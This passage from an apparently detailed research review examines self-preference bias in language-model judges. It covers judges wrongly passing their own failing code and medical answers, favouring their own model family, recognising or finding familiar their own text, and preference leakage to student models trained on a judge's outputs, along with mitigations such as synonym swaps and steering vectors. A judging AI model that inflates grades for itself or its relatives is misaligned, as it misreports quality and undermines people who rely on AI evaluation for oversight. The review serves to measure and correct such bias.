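The ratios were much smaller on IFEval. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two were significantly above it, Qwen3 235B (1.30) and Gemma 3 27B (1.08). GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but its outputs had failed only 32 criteria, of which it wrongly passed seven as a judge, so the interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

A judge that passes almost everything can also have a ratio near 1, even though it is useless for measuring honesty. Gemma 3 4B passed 141 of the 143 criteria that its own answers failed, and about 96% of those that unrelated models failed. Even if it had passed all 143, its ratio would have been only 1.04.

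Pombal and colleagues also used IFEval to compare grading formats, leaving out GPT-5 and the Claude models to save money. Self-preference was clearly worst when judges compared two answers side by side. Scoring one answer at a time gave about the same bias as using a rubric, so the improvement seems to come from avoiding direct comparison. Asking about one criterion at a time gave slightly more bias than presenting the whole list, possibly because a narrow question makes it easier to excuse a failure.

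### Medical advice

On HealthBench, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by 10.9. To calculate this, Pombal and colleagues subtracted the five-judge majority-vote score for each model from the judge's score for that model. They then subtracted the judge's average difference across all 12 models to remove general leniency.

A gap of 4.6 points could change which of two leading models ranks higher, but some of it may come from error in the majority vote used as the reference. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge also gave GPT-5 a score 1.9 points above the majority vote's, more than the 1.5 points it added to its own score. Perhaps the majority scored GPT-5's answers too low and the better judges scored them more accurately.

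Gemma 3 4B's bonus has another possible explanation, since weak judges tend to squeeze scores together and so overrate poor answers. But that can't explain its scores for two better models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B are almost equally good by majority vote, at 57.2 and 57.1 points, yet Gemma 3 4B overrated Gemma 3 12B by 8.5 points and underrated Qwen3 30B by 2.1. This 10.6-point gap is strong evidence of family preference, at least in this judge.

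The other ten judges shifted their own scores by less than 3 points, five of them downward, so these large effects are exceptions even within one study.

Several judges also had ratios below 1 on HealthBench: 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.80 for Llama 4 Scout, 0.90 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.96 for Qwen3 4B. (Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.93 is not statistically distinguishable from 1.) Taken at face value, these ratios mean the judges graded their own outputs more harshly than those of other models. Both Llama models and Claude Haiku had favored their own outputs on code, so the direction of a judge's bias can vary between tasks.

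Some of these reversals depend on which unrelated models are included in the calculation. Pombal and colleagues repeated it with only the unrelated models whose answers were similar in quality to the judge's own. Claude Haiku's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, changing from a bias against itself to one in its favor. GPT-5's fell from 1.54 to 1.38. The Llama ratios hardly changed, so only the Llama reversals clearly remain.

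A judge can raise its own score even when this ratio is below 1. Llama 4 Scout wrongly passed 25% of the criteria its own answers failed and 31% of those that unrelated models' answers failed, yet it raised its own score by 2.6 points. Its answers failed about 25,400 criteria, compared with an average of 17,800 for unrelated models, so the lower rate still gave it more wrong passes, about 6,300 compared with 5,500 for the average unrelated model.

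### Which criteria are most exposed

Some HealthBench criteria allow more self-preference than others. Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to about 212,000 verdicts to estimate which kinds of criteria make a judge more likely to wrongly pass its own failures in particular. The results are odds ratios, so a ratio of 2 would raise the share of its own failures that a judge wrongly passes from 10% on an ordinary criterion to about 18%.

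Criteria under the communication theme had the largest odds ratio, 6.5, which would raise the 10% to 42%, but the estimate is very uncertain (interval 1.1 to 38). A separate label for criteria about communication quality showed no effect (0.97), so these results don't establish that every judgment of tone is suspect. Emergency referrals and global health each had an odds ratio of about 2.1.

Negative criteria, which describe a fault such as wordiness, had an odds ratio of 1.08. That would raise the 10% to about 10.7%, a statistically significant but tiny effect. This result alone gives little reason to rewrite the negative criteria common in honesty rubrics.

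Length mattered more, at least for code. When Pombal and colleagues sorted each judge's programs by length, the average ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter and 5.3 for the longest. On HealthBench the ratio rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval it showed no steady trend. Longer answers are probably harder to check, which leaves more room for a judge's preferences to affect the grade.

### Judging whether a model behaved well

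Medical criteria assess both what a model knows and how it responds. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, is a closer match to disposition experiments. In some of its 500 prompts, a lonely child treats the chatbot as a companion, and in others someone wants help deceiving or tracking a child. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe), and a score of 1.7 or more counted as unacceptable.

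The researchers then asked whether judges were easier on their own family. If $p$ is the probability that a judge calls a response unacceptable, their regression is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \cdot [\text{same family}] + \text{judge} + \text{responding model}.$$

The judge term accounts for how strict each judge is, and the model term accounts for some models behaving worse than others. With both included, $\beta$ is the change in the log-odds of an "unacceptable" verdict when the judge and the response come from the same model family. The estimate was −0.350, which multiplies the odds by about 0.70.

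The effect in percentage points depends on how often an unrelated judge would call the response unacceptable. If that rate is 50%, the rate for a related judge of equal strictness would be 41%. A rate of 30% would fall to 23%, and a rate of 10% to 7%. The bias is therefore largest for borderline behavior, where a disposition experiment is also most likely to find an effect.

The "same family" coefficient measures only how judges treat their own responses. The regression used 7,489 verdicts, almost exactly the 7,500 that three judges would give on 500 responses from each of five models. Among those five models, the only same-family pairs are each judge and itself. The coefficient therefore does not show whether Claude would be equally lenient toward a smaller Claude model, let alone a Qwen model trained on Claude's writing.

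The p-value of 2 in a billion probably overstates the certainty. The regression has no term for individual prompts, so it treats verdicts on the same prompt as independent. Its measure of quality also comes from the three judges, with no human labels.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found no strong pattern of self-preference in the raw failure rates, and correcting for the bias did not substantially change how the models compared. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. A bias of a few points can't account for a gap that large, but it would matter much more in a training experiment that raises honesty by 10 points.

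### When a judge is right to prefer itself

Chen and colleagues make the best case for limited concern, finding that when the strongest judges preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and Llama-3.3-70B chose its own math answer, that answer was right 95% of the time, and the result for Qwen2.5-72B was similar. On general knowledge and code, the figure for the strongest judges was between 81% and 89%.

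These figures are weaker evidence of a judge's fairness than they seem. Suppose that, of 100 such questions, a strong model is right on 95 and its weak rival is right on the other five. A judge that always chose the strong model's answer without reading either one would be right 95% of the time, but wrong on all five questions where the rival was right.

Strong judges often preferred their own answers on questions they had got wrong. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one 86% of the time in math and 73% in general knowledge, compared with 55% and 52% for choosing its own answer overall. On code, when their own program failed and the other was correct, the larger models still preferred their own roughly 50% to 75% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. Guessing on hard questions explains part of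 this.

Judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues compared judges that answered immediately, judges that first wrote out some reasoning, and models trained to reason at length. The rate fell from each group to the next, with larger relative drops in math and code than in general knowledge.

Pombal and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 0.98 at its default setting and about 1.6 when they set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. More effort did not clearly reduce GPT-5's bias either. The two findings can both be true, because one measures how often a judge wrongly passes its own outputs and the other compares that rate with its rate for other models' outputs. If reasoning helps a judge catch other models' mistakes more than its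 own, both error rates fall and the ratio rises.

In math, an answer key shows whether a judge was right to prefer an output from its own model family. Preferences about honesty are harder to check, because a Claude judge may prefer Claude's way of admitting a mistake either because it is clearer or because it is familiar, and the verdict is the same in both cases.

### Small, absent and reversed effects

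Other recent studies mostly find self-preference. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), six models answered 150 prompts and then rated all the answers from 1 to 10. A regression compared each rating with the average from the other five judges. Five of the six judges favored their own answers, four of them significantly, and the combined estimate was 0.38 points. Gemma 4 26B added 0.82 points to its own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's overall bias was close to zero, perhaps because the prompts covered several subjects and its bias changes direction between them.

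Casu and colleagues also tested for a preference between ordinary language models, which write one word after another, and diffusion models, which fill in and refine a whole block of text at once. DiffusionGemma marked down other diffusion models by 0.46 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked down other ordinary models by 0.21. The researchers contrast this with the usual finding that judges favor related models.

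DiffusionGemma's apparent reversal may instead reflect a preference for a close relative. Its developers made it by retraining Gemma 4 26B, which was also on the panel but counted as the opposite type. Favoring that model would raise the average for the opposite type and make DiffusionGemma's own type look worse by comparison. The regression has no separate term for family, so it can't distinguish this effect from a true reversal. Claude Haiku had no relative on the panel, so family preference can't explain its smaller effect.

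Self-preference was more uniform in a study of image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions, which produced about 1.3 million scores. The researchers standardized the scores first by judge and then by caption writer, to adjust for differences in strictness and caption quality. All 12 models favored their own captions, and models within some families also favored each other's.

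The highest result was 3.02 standard deviations, for InternVL2.5-8B, but the second standardization removes information about the size of the bias. With 12 judges, the value can't go much above 3.3, and a judge can approach that limit by scoring only slightly higher than 11 others whose scores nearly match. The study is good evidence that the bias is common among these models, but it provides little evidence of how much the bias would change a score.

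At the low end, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, describe their judges' family preferences as "only minor". Large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models compared feedback on short stories, including feedback from smaller models of the same three families. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its preference counted only if the two verdicts agreed. This result may be consistent with the 6.7-point effect that Awuni and colleagues found for earlier chat answers, since an effect of that size could seem minor when ranking very different models. Chae and colleagues came closest to a null result, but their judges scored sets of story elements and never saw another model's prose.

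The table brings together the sizes so far. Its rows use different units, so their numbers do not form a ranking.

| Study | Judges | Task | Size | Control for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pombal and colleagues | 12 | Code | Wrongly passed own failures 0.8 to 20 times as often as unrelated models' | Program tests |
| Pombal and colleagues | 12 | Simple instructions | 0.98 to 1.47 times as often | Programmatic checks |
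| Pombal and colleagues | 12 | Medical conversations | 0.71 to 1.54 times as often; own score shifted by −2.1 to +10.9 points out of 100 | Majority vote of five judges |
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | 3 | Child safety | Odds of calling own response unacceptable about 30% lower | Other judges' verdicts on the same models |
| Chen and colleagues | 11 | Math | Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one 86% of the time | Answer key |
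| Casu and colleagues | 6 | Mixed prompts | 0.38 points on a scale from 1 to 10 | Average of the other judges |
| Koyama and colleagues | 12 | Image captions | All favored themselves, by up to 3.02 standard deviations | Standardization by judge and caption writer |
| Awuni and colleagues | 4 | Chat answers | 6.7 percentage points more support for own family | Other judges' verdicts, with human labels for some pairs |
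| *The Judge Is Not Impartial* | 8 | Medical answers | 1.22 positions in a ranking of eight | Other judges' rankings |
| Chae and colleagues | 10 | Sets of story elements | 0.18 points on a scale from 1 to 7; 0.003 without two judges | Regression on all judges' scores |

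## Do judges recognize their own text, or favor what is familiar?

Researchers have two main explanations for self-preference. The recognition explanation is that a judge can tell which text is its own and favors it for that reason. The familiarity explanation is that a judge favors text it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A model can usually predict its own text easily, so familiarity would lead a judge to favor its own text even without recognizing it.

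If recognition causes the bias, a judge that can't identify its own answers shouldn't favor them, and training it to identify them should make it more biased. If familiarity causes the bias, the judge shouldn't favor its own answer over an equally predictable one from another source. In the honesty example, the Claude judge has no text of its own to recognize, but it may find the student's Claude-like prose familiar.

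### The case for recognition

The explanation that judges favor their own text because they recognize it comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 2,000 news articles from two collections that also contain human-written summaries. They then gave each model unlabeled pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. In one task the model had to choose the better summary, and in the other it had to choose the one it had written. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

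GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human-written ones. GPT-4 also favored its own summaries more than their quality seemed to justify. Human annotators preferred them to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, but GPT-4's preference was considerably stronger.

Three models are too few to establish a link between recognition and preference, so Panickssery and colleagues changed recognition directly. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer the authorship question correctly, using pairs from 500 articles. Recognition rose above 90% in both models. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference increased roughly linearly with recognition, and training on one news collection carried over to the other.

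Fine-tuning might have changed the judges in ways unrelated to authorship. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on other tasks, such as judging the length, vowel count or reading difficulty of summaries, and trained some to always answer "1" or to answer at random. These versions showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference, which suggests that fine-tuning does not raise self-preference unless recognition rises too.

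Judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to the fine-tuned models', with an average preference of 0.46 for the fine-tuned models' summaries, where 0.5 means no preference. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that fine-tuning had improved the models' writing and they identified their summaries by quality.

The researchers also labeled the summaries with their sources and sometimes swapped the labels. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other, the labels made no clear difference. So a stated author can sway a judge, but the experiment does not show that a judge identifies the author without a label.

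Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove causation. Their training task and preference test look almost the same, since both show two summaries and ask the model to choose one. A model that has learned to pick its own summary in the first may keep doing so in the second. The original preference is also in doubt, since it disappeared when *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* subtracted the effect of guessing. The judges tested in that paper were also about as uncertain about their own losing answers as about other models', which is hard to explain if they recognized their own.

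### Can newer models identify their own text?

Later studies disagree about how well models recognize their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models and found little self-recognition. The models rarely answered "yes" when asked whether they had written a text. Most scored below 90%, the accuracy a model would get by always answering "no" if one text in ten were its own. They also performed close to chance when asked which of the ten had written a text.

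In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. They tested 21 models on summaries, chat answers, safety questions and code. Models generally recognized their own text better when they compared two texts than when they saw one alone.

Models also tended to identify whichever text they rated better as their own. In the pairwise tests, how often a model chose its own text as better accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in its recognition accuracy, depending on the task. A strong model can therefore appear good at recognizing its own text when the other text comes from a weak model. A weak model can score below chance because it identifies the stronger model's text as its own.

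To separate recognition from this habit, St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurately each model would recognize its own text against that of a rival with the same Elo score, a rating computed from people's votes between anonymous chatbots. When the models compared two texts, the estimates were 78% for Qwen 3.0 80B, 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72% for Claude Opus 4.1, 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 48% for Claude Haiku 3.5, no better than guessing. When they saw one text at a time, Opus 4.1 fell to about 62%, and Qwen and Gemini fell to 51%.

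Some models can therefore recognize their own text, even when the alternative comes from a model with an equal Elo score. But equal scores do not guarantee equally good answers to a given question, and the study did not control for length or correctness. The weaker results for single texts matter for disposition experiments, which often grade one answer at a time.

A model might also respond differently to its own text even if it can't report having written it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured this through the entropy of each model's next-word predictions, without asking about authorship. Entropy is lower when the model assigns most of the probability to fewer words. Each of five models had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's.

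The drop in entropy was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters but reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy) in models with about 70 billion, which is equivalent to choosing among roughly 10% to 33% fewer words. A judge could use this internal signal to recognize its own text, but the signal is also close to what "predictable text" means in the familiarity explanation.

### Measuring familiarity

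A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure how familiar an answer is to a judge, researchers run the answer through the judge and record the probability the judge assigns to each token in the answer.

Suppose a judge gives the three words of "I was wrong" the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their natural logarithms, or log-probabilities, are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, with a mean of −1.39. Perplexity converts the mean into an equivalent number of choices:

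$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right) = e^{1.39} \approx 4.$$

On average, each word in the sentence was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely words. If every word had a probability of 0.5, the mean log-probability would be −0.69 and the perplexity 2. Familiar text has a high log-probability and a low perplexity.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges favor low-perplexity text. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Eight of the models in those conversations also acted as judges.

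GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The 52-point difference probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons, so some of the remaining 278 votes may be errors or matters of taste. In one of those 278 comparisons, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. The voter preferred GPT-3.5's list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

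To test familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and people chose the first answer. Most judges favored the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, and four of them did so more strongly than people. When they separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not, preferences in the two groups looked similar at any given difference in perplexity for four of the six models tested. The judges seemed to reward predictable text whether or not they had written it.

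This result supports the familiarity explanation, but mostly in old and weak models. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they could not test the explanation on the most biased judge. Another judge, oasst-pythia-12b, favored predictable text more than people did. If familiarity were the whole explanation, it should have overrated its own answers, but it underrated them.

The panel study by Awuni and colleagues provides newer evidence, which concerns family preference. They computed each judge's mean log-probability for the first 400 characters of every answer. It was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. No judge graded its own text, so a judge could only have "recognized" an answer by mistaking the text of another model in its family for its own.

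They then added familiarity to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length. The coefficient for a shared family fell from 0.299 to 0.116 on the log-odds scale. For two answers that would otherwise split a judge's support evenly, this lowers the related answer's share from 57.4% to 52.9%. The remaining effect was still statistically significant, and familiarity itself also strongly predicted which answer the judge supported.

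### Why the 61% drop is not a causal share

The coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding from this that familiarity causes 61% of family preference.

One reason is that adding a variable to a regression on log-odds can change the other coefficients even if the new variable is unrelated to the others. Suppose that sharing the judge's family always multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 4. This raises its chance of winning from 80% to 94% on easy questions and from 20% to 50% on hard ones. A regression that includes difficulty gives family a coefficient of ln 4, or 1.39. If half of the questions are easy and half are hard, the overall chance rises from 50% to 72%, and a regression without difficulty gives a coefficient of only 0.95. The coefficients differ even though the effect of family is the same, so the change in the coefficient when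 a variable is added does not measure the share of the effect that the variable explains.

More seriously, something else could cause both familiarity and preference. Suppose Qwen's developers trained their models on many answers with headings and bullet points, and also trained them to rate such answers highly. The format would be predictable to Qwen, but its predictability would not be the reason for the high ratings. Making the text harder to predict while keeping the format would leave the bias in place.

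Familiar text may also be better in ways that the other controls miss, in which case the analysis would overstate the effect of familiarity. It could also understate that effect, because the first 400 characters may not represent a long answer, and some of the remaining 0.116 could still come from familiarity. To settle the question, a researcher would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

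### Evidence that favors recognition

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine open-weight judges. For each judge, they sorted all the outputs into four groups by the judge's perplexity and recalculated the self-preference ratio within each group. If familiarity explained the bias, the ratio should have dropped to about 1.

In the most predictable group, the ratio was still 1.48 on code, but 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on simple instructions. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative. Even within the most predictable group, a judge's own programs may have been more familiar than the rest, so the comparison does not fully control for familiarity.

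Recognition separated the cases more clearly. The researchers asked each judge whether it had written each output. On code, the ratio for the judge's own programs was 1.88 when it said it had written them and 0.72 when it did not. The ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on medical conversations, and 1.16 and 1.09 on simple instructions. On code, length also mattered more than perplexity.

The habit that St. Amand and colleagues describe could also explain the code result, which looks like strong support for recognition. If a judge mistakes a faulty program for a correct one, it will tend both to pass the program and to claim it as its own. The same error about quality would then produce both answers, and recognition would not have caused either.

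### Changing the text

Experiments that alter an answer can test the explanations more directly. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025), models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained each choice. They then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. When a judge's own answer was the wrong one, its preference for that answer correlated at 0.63 with recognizing it as its own.

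The researchers had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. They say the changes were so subtle that they themselves could not tell which version was the original. The table gives the results for four judges outside their main group.

| Judge | Recognized its own answers, before and after | Chose the correct rival answer over its own wrong one, before and after |
|---|---|---|
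| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3%, 7.1% | 26.8%, 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0%, 65.9% | 28.8%, 32.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76.2%, 72.9% | 28.3%, 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2%, 42.8% | 60.6%, 63.9% |

A two-word change raised every judge's accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points, but most of the errors remained. After the change, gpt-oss-20B still chose its own wrong answer 69% of the time.

Worse writing does not seem to explain the improvement. Thirty human annotators compared 500 original answers with their altered versions and found no difference in quality. In the main group, judges' verdicts also changed much more when their own answers were altered than when other models' answers were altered in the same way.

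Mahbub and Feng interpret this as evidence for recognition. Familiarity would also produce this result, because a synonym replaces a word the judge generated with one it probably found less likely. Mistral's results also fit the recognition explanation poorly, because it almost never identified its own answers but usually preferred them when they were wrong, and it improved the most after the synonym changes.

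A smaller test on code suggests the same. Another model rewrote a judge's faulty programs in a different style without changing what they did. After the rewrite, the judge Llama-3.3-70B chose GPT-3.5's correct program over its own faulty one 55% of the time, up from 23%. Its recognition rate barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. These figures come from only about 22 programs, so they are weak evidence at best.

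The researchers next tried to remove differences in style by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own words. Recognition and bias both rose, although both should have fallen if style were the main cue. Once the styles matched, the judges seemed to choose the answer they agreed with and attribute it to themselves. The paraphrases might also have weakened the rivals' arguments, since the human quality check covered only the synonym replacements.

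To compare the effects of style and agreement, Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations, attaching the judge's prose to the rival's choice and the rival's prose to the judge's choice. The three larger models then became more likely to choose the rival's correct answer. The weaker models became less accurate, because the rival's prose made their own wrong choice more convincing. Style can therefore outweigh agreement in some judges, but rewriting the prose does not remove a preference for answers the judge agrees with.

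The synonym method can also reduce accuracy. Across all pairs, including those in which the judge's own answer was correct, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell for the other three, with the largest drop, 2.8 points, for DeepSeek-V3. Some judges had become less likely to prefer their own answers even when those answers were correct.

### Changing the judge

Researchers can also alter the judge's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, instead of changing the text itself. Earlier work suggested this could work. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes experiments that found a direction in Llama 3 8B's activations that made the model claim or deny having written a text. The chat version of the model could recognize its own writing, while the version before chat training did poorly.

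*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a vote among three unrelated models decided which summary was better. The researchers subtracted the judge's average activations over biased verdicts from its average over unbiased ones, then added this difference, called a steering vector, to its activations while it made new decisions. Steering reversed 97% of the biased verdicts, compared with 49% for fine-tuning the judge on examples of good verdicts and none for a written reminder about self-preference.

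The same vector also reversed many correct verdicts. When the researchers built it from unlabeled summaries, it overturned 87% of the judge's correct verdicts for its own summary, but only 23% of its correct verdicts for GPT-3.5's. A judge that always chose the other model's summary would produce a similar pattern, because it would reverse every verdict for its own summary, right or wrong. The vector seems to push the judge away from its own text without making it better at assessing quality. Another vector, which the researchers found by optimization, also corrected 97% of the biased verdicts but overturned about half of the correct ones.

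The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the cause of self-preference. The vector could have weakened the judge's recognition of its own text, its preference for familiar text, or a general tendency to pick one kind of summary. The researchers also tried it on only one small judge.

Asking a judge to reason before it decides is easier, but has had mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* subtracted the effect of guessing, the benefit became inconsistent, and reasoning tended to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

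Structured scoring had a more consistent effect. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models using 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers then paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a 10-point scale. They measured self-preference as how much more often a judge chose its own answer from these pairs than a baseline that excluded its own answers would predict.

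Next, the judges compared answers on one dimension at a time, without giving a single overall verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. A reduction of that size would lower an excess preference of 15 percentage points to about 10.

Yang and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on quick impressions because an overall verdict requires them to consider too much at once. This explanation fits both recognition and familiarity, since either could shape an impression. The measure also relies on two language models to decide which answers are equally good. On deliberately difficult cases, they agreed with human experts 79.8% of the time, so some of the paired answers may differ in quality.

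### A student that writes like its generator

A judge could mistake the student's answers for its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20B to make this kind of mistake by identifying text written by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own. After this training, it ranked Qwen's answers to 805 everyday requests 1.14 positions higher on average than before. Qwen, trained to identify text from gpt-oss-120B as its own, ranked that model's answers 0.33 positions higher.

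A judge can thus favor text that it did not write. Training in the format most like the judging task produced the largest shifts, and other formats gave weaker, less consistent results. A third model, Llama 3.1 8B, usually ranked its own answers lower after learning to claim them. In the honesty example, nobody has trained Claude to claim the student's text, so Claude would have to mistake that text for its own without such training.

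Familiarity is the more direct concern because it can bias Claude's scores even if Claude has no belief about who wrote the answers. The student's answers only need to be more predictable to Claude than the control's. Training on thousands of Claude's conversations could easily make them so, while training on ordinary chat would be less likely to. If both models learn from Claude's prose, as in Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment, familiarity should raise both scores and largely cancel out. With an open-weight judge, the experimenter can check for a difference in familiarity by comparing the judge's perplexity on the two models' answers.

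A matched control of this kind would not remove the preference for shared opinions that appeared after paraphrasing. Suppose the student learns from Claude's conversations that leaving out a doubt counts as deception. A Claude judge might mark the student's answers as honest because they meet that standard, even if human readers care more about whether the main claim is true. The control, which learned Claude's style but not its view of honesty, would not get this benefit, and rewriting both sets of answers in neutral prose would not remove the difference.

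## Does the favor extend to models trained on the judge's data?

In the honesty example, the judge is Claude and the student is a Qwen model trained on Claude's conversations. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement on general chat answers and found that judges often favor such students, sometimes by a wide margin.

The paper distinguishes three ways in which a judge can be related to the generator. The two can be the same model, they can belong to the same family, or one can inherit from the other, meaning that its developers started from the other model or trained it on that model's outputs. The main experiments use the same model as judge and generator.

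### A contest between two students

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They used versions of both models without chat training, because a chat model might already have learned from another model's answers. The fine-tuned models then answered the 500 difficult questions in the Arena-Hard benchmark and the 805 requests in AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama compared their answers in pairs.

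On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o and Gemini each preferred the Mistral student that had learned from its own answers.

| Judge | Wins for GPT-4o's student | Wins for Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of generator $i$. The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student:

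$$A(i,j) = \frac{W(i,i) + W(i,j)}{2}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i) - A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j) - A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right].$$

The two judges' figures for GPT-4o's student average 45.95%, and the 55.1% that GPT-4o gave is 19.9% higher than that average. Their figures for Gemini's student average 54.05%, and the 63.2% that Gemini gave is 16.9% higher. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

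Both judges read the same answers, so any difference in quality that both detect largely cancels out, as in the column-wise comparison by Awuni and colleagues. But the score is a relative percentage, so its size depends on how evenly matched the students are. If the students are equal and there are no ties, the score equals the gap between the judges in percentage points, which is 18.3 here. If one student won only 20% of comparisons on average, the same gap would produce a score of 28.6%.

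The score also can't show which judge is biased. GPT-4o may have added 18.3 points to the win rate of a student that deserved 36.8%, Gemini may have taken 18.3 points from a student that deserved 55.1%, or both may have contributed. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Measured against their choices, Gemini was the most biased judge and Llama the least. This ranking is tentative because a win rate from 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points.

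Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth generator and judge. The table averages the scores from the two benchmarks.

| Generators, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
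| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Four of the six pairs show clear leakage, and the other two both include Llama. That agrees with the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in which Claude and GPT judges favored other models of their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

How much a judge favors its own student probably depends on the rival student. A fixed bonus explains the table poorly. It could fit the other five scores for the Mistral students only if Llama marked its own student down, and the Gemini-Claude pair would then score at least 20%, not 11.8%. Llama may rate the style that GPT-4o teaches about as highly as its own. The two judges would then agree, and their score would be near zero even though both reward a familiar style.

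The scores barely changed over three repeats. Rewording the judges' instructions changed them more, raising the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%, so small differences between scores mean little.

### When leakage is stronger

Most of the follow-up experiments used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, which start from an average score of 23.6%.

Real training sets often mix sources, so the researchers replaced part of each generator's data with text written by people or by various other models. Each mixture had 30,000 examples, with 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% from the generator. Leakage rose with the generator's share, and no threshold separated safe mixtures from unsafe ones.

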